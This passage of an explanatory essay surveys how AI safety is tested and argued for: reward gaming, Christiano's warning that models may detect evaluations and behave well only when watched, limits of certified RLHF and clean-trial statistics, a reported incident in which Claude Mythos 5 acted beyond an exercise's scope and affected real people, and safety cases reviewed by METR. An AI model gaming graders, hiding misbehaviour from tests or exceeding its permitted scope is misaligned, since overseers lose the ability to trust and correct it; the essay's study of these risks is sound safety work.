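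The evidence that the loop can fail is stronger than the evidence that this remedy works. The derivation assumes that retraining the reward model has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. The remedy also relies on accurate feedback. If the judges can't see the harm, retraining the reward model on their choices will teach it the same mistake.

### Models that game their grading

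A grader sees only part of what a model does, which matters more as models take on longer tasks. If a coding agent earns one point for a cheat nobody notices and loses ten for one the grader catches, cheating gains points on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in eleven. Training on these rewards makes obvious cheating rarer but makes cheating more common where the grader seldom looks.

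Christiano, who now runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He argued this more fully earlier that year in *Returning to ARC*. Developers can penalise bad behaviour whenever they find it, but the model may still pursue reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. If they catch that model and retrain it, they may be rewarding it for preventing detection next time.

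Christiano worries more about a model with ambitious long-term goals, although it might look better aligned. Today's models can already detect evaluations, and one with the goal of being widely deployed would have a reason to behave perfectly in all of them. He sees no way for training on behaviour to penalise such a model. Two models can give the same responses in every training situation and differ elsewhere, and any loss calculated from those responses will be the same for both.

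This argument doesn't show which of the two models training will produce. Christiano says it is unclear whether more of the current training would make models pursue reward consistently, and he gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In some experiments, good conduct has also carried over to new situations. But a developer who wants to guarantee that a model isn't withholding bad behaviour needs evidence beyond the training loss, such as an understanding of how the model works internally.

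### What certified training certifies

The exact optimum of RLHF leaves every response a positive probability, so the most that its objective could offer is a proven bound. The method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has one. It trains the model to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\left\{J_C(\pi) - d,\ 0\right\}$$

where *J*_R is the average helpfulness reward, *J*_C is the average harm score, *d* is the permitted average and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*_max, some model can meet the limit, and λ is at least *R*_max/ε, then the best model's average harm score is at most *d* + ε. Exceeding the limit by more than ε would cost more than *R*_max, and no improvement in helpfulness could make up for that. For example, with rewards of up to 10 and an ε of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000.

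A model can meet a limit on average harm and still answer every prompt on one topic harmfully. If harmless answers score 0, harmful ones score 1 and *d* is 0.05, the model may answer one prompt in 20 harmfully. If one prompt in 20 is about weapons, it could answer all of those harmfully. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety on average and not for each response, and explain that a worst-case limit on every response would make the optimisation brittle.

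The theorem describes a perfect optimum, but the actual training runs used a moderate λ chosen without reference to *R*_max. Human evaluators still preferred the resulting model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary and hostile prompts, so the method may well make models safer. However, its guarantee is much narrower than its name suggests. SmoothLLM, another defence, has a guarantee that covers small changes to a prompt's text but not the same request in different words.

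### What hosting changes

Hosting a model helps most with behaviours that never appeared in training and settings that training didn't cover. A company can collect failures from real conversations and train on them, and block similar requests in the meantime. It can also withhold internet access or other tools in situations it hasn't tested. None of these measures affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

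While the weights stay secret, outsiders can retrain a hosted model only through whatever fine-tuning service the company sells. The company's own updates can still weaken refusals, so it has to test each new version. It also has to check that its other safeguards are working. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers that worsened its rating of chemical and biological risk.

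### How many clean tests are enough

If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls below 5% once *np* exceeds 3. After *n* clean trials, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to rule out a higher failure rate, and what they would cost at one cent each.

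| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 |
| 2.4 in a million | 1.25 million | $12,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |

The middle row shows the rate that remained after ideal training in the earlier example, where the reward gap was one point. A developer could feasibly test for this rate.

These figures hold only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The figures also hold only if the developer planned a single test of a single model. A developer who tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 3/*n*, should expect one to pass all *n* trials by luck. Retraining on the failures and then testing on the same prompts also invalidates the bound, because the model may have learned to handle only those prompts.

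A model that can recognise tests causes a larger error. If it misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real, and recognises 99.9% of tests as tests, it will fail one test in 100,000. A developer could measure this failure rate precisely and still underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in real use by a factor of 1,000.

The bound applies only to inputs like those sampled, however many trials there are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people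 and organisations.

That is a failure rate of 21%, which nobody could have predicted from trials without failures in ordinary chat, however many they ran. The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary chat, where the model has no network to break into and the safeguards are on.

Finding failures that have already happened can be just as hard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An AI-assisted search had selected those transcripts, but it missed others in which Claude had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those,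 and the search found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. Adding more transcripts like these would lower the rate without making any model safer.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures. If a risky kind of request makes up one in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 trials of it without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on its contribution to the overall failure rate. Random sampling would need 10 million conversations without a failure to establish the same bound. Concentrating trials this way works only if someone has identified the kind of request and the tester knows how common it is.

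In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated each tested prompt's probability of producing a harmful response. They found that the highest probability in a sample rose predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast some failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecast depends on the later prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones, so a new method of attack could make it useless.

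In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested two methods for estimating how likely a small model is to produce an output too rare to find by random sampling. One method searched for inputs that produced the rare output, and the other extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both worked better than random sampling, and searching for inputs worked best.

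ARC's current programme, which Christiano describes in *Returning to ARC*, is meant to replace sampling a network's outputs with explaining its behaviour. Someone who understood why a network behaves as it does could predict when that behaviour would change, and could tell whether a model is truthful only when it believes it is in training. Nobody can do this for a large model yet. Christiano points out that even to predict how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems, researchers have to run it and count. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

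### Safety cases in place of guarantees

Developers are now trying to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can rely on containment and monitoring as well as training, so it doesn't require proof that a dangerous capability is gone.

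OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

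In November, OpenAI described its current safety practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These safeguards are most valuable if training has failed to remove a dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company has also begun to let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to examine its models' alignment and its monitoring.

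Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument in eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown to the company. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Anthropic says each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify much more confidence only if they would fail for different reasons, and a model that was good at hiding its aims might undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness and sudden changes as models scale among the argument's limitations. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

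METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has twice accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. It agreed, partly because of its own tests, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

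In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

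Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The main reason will weaken as the models become more capable.
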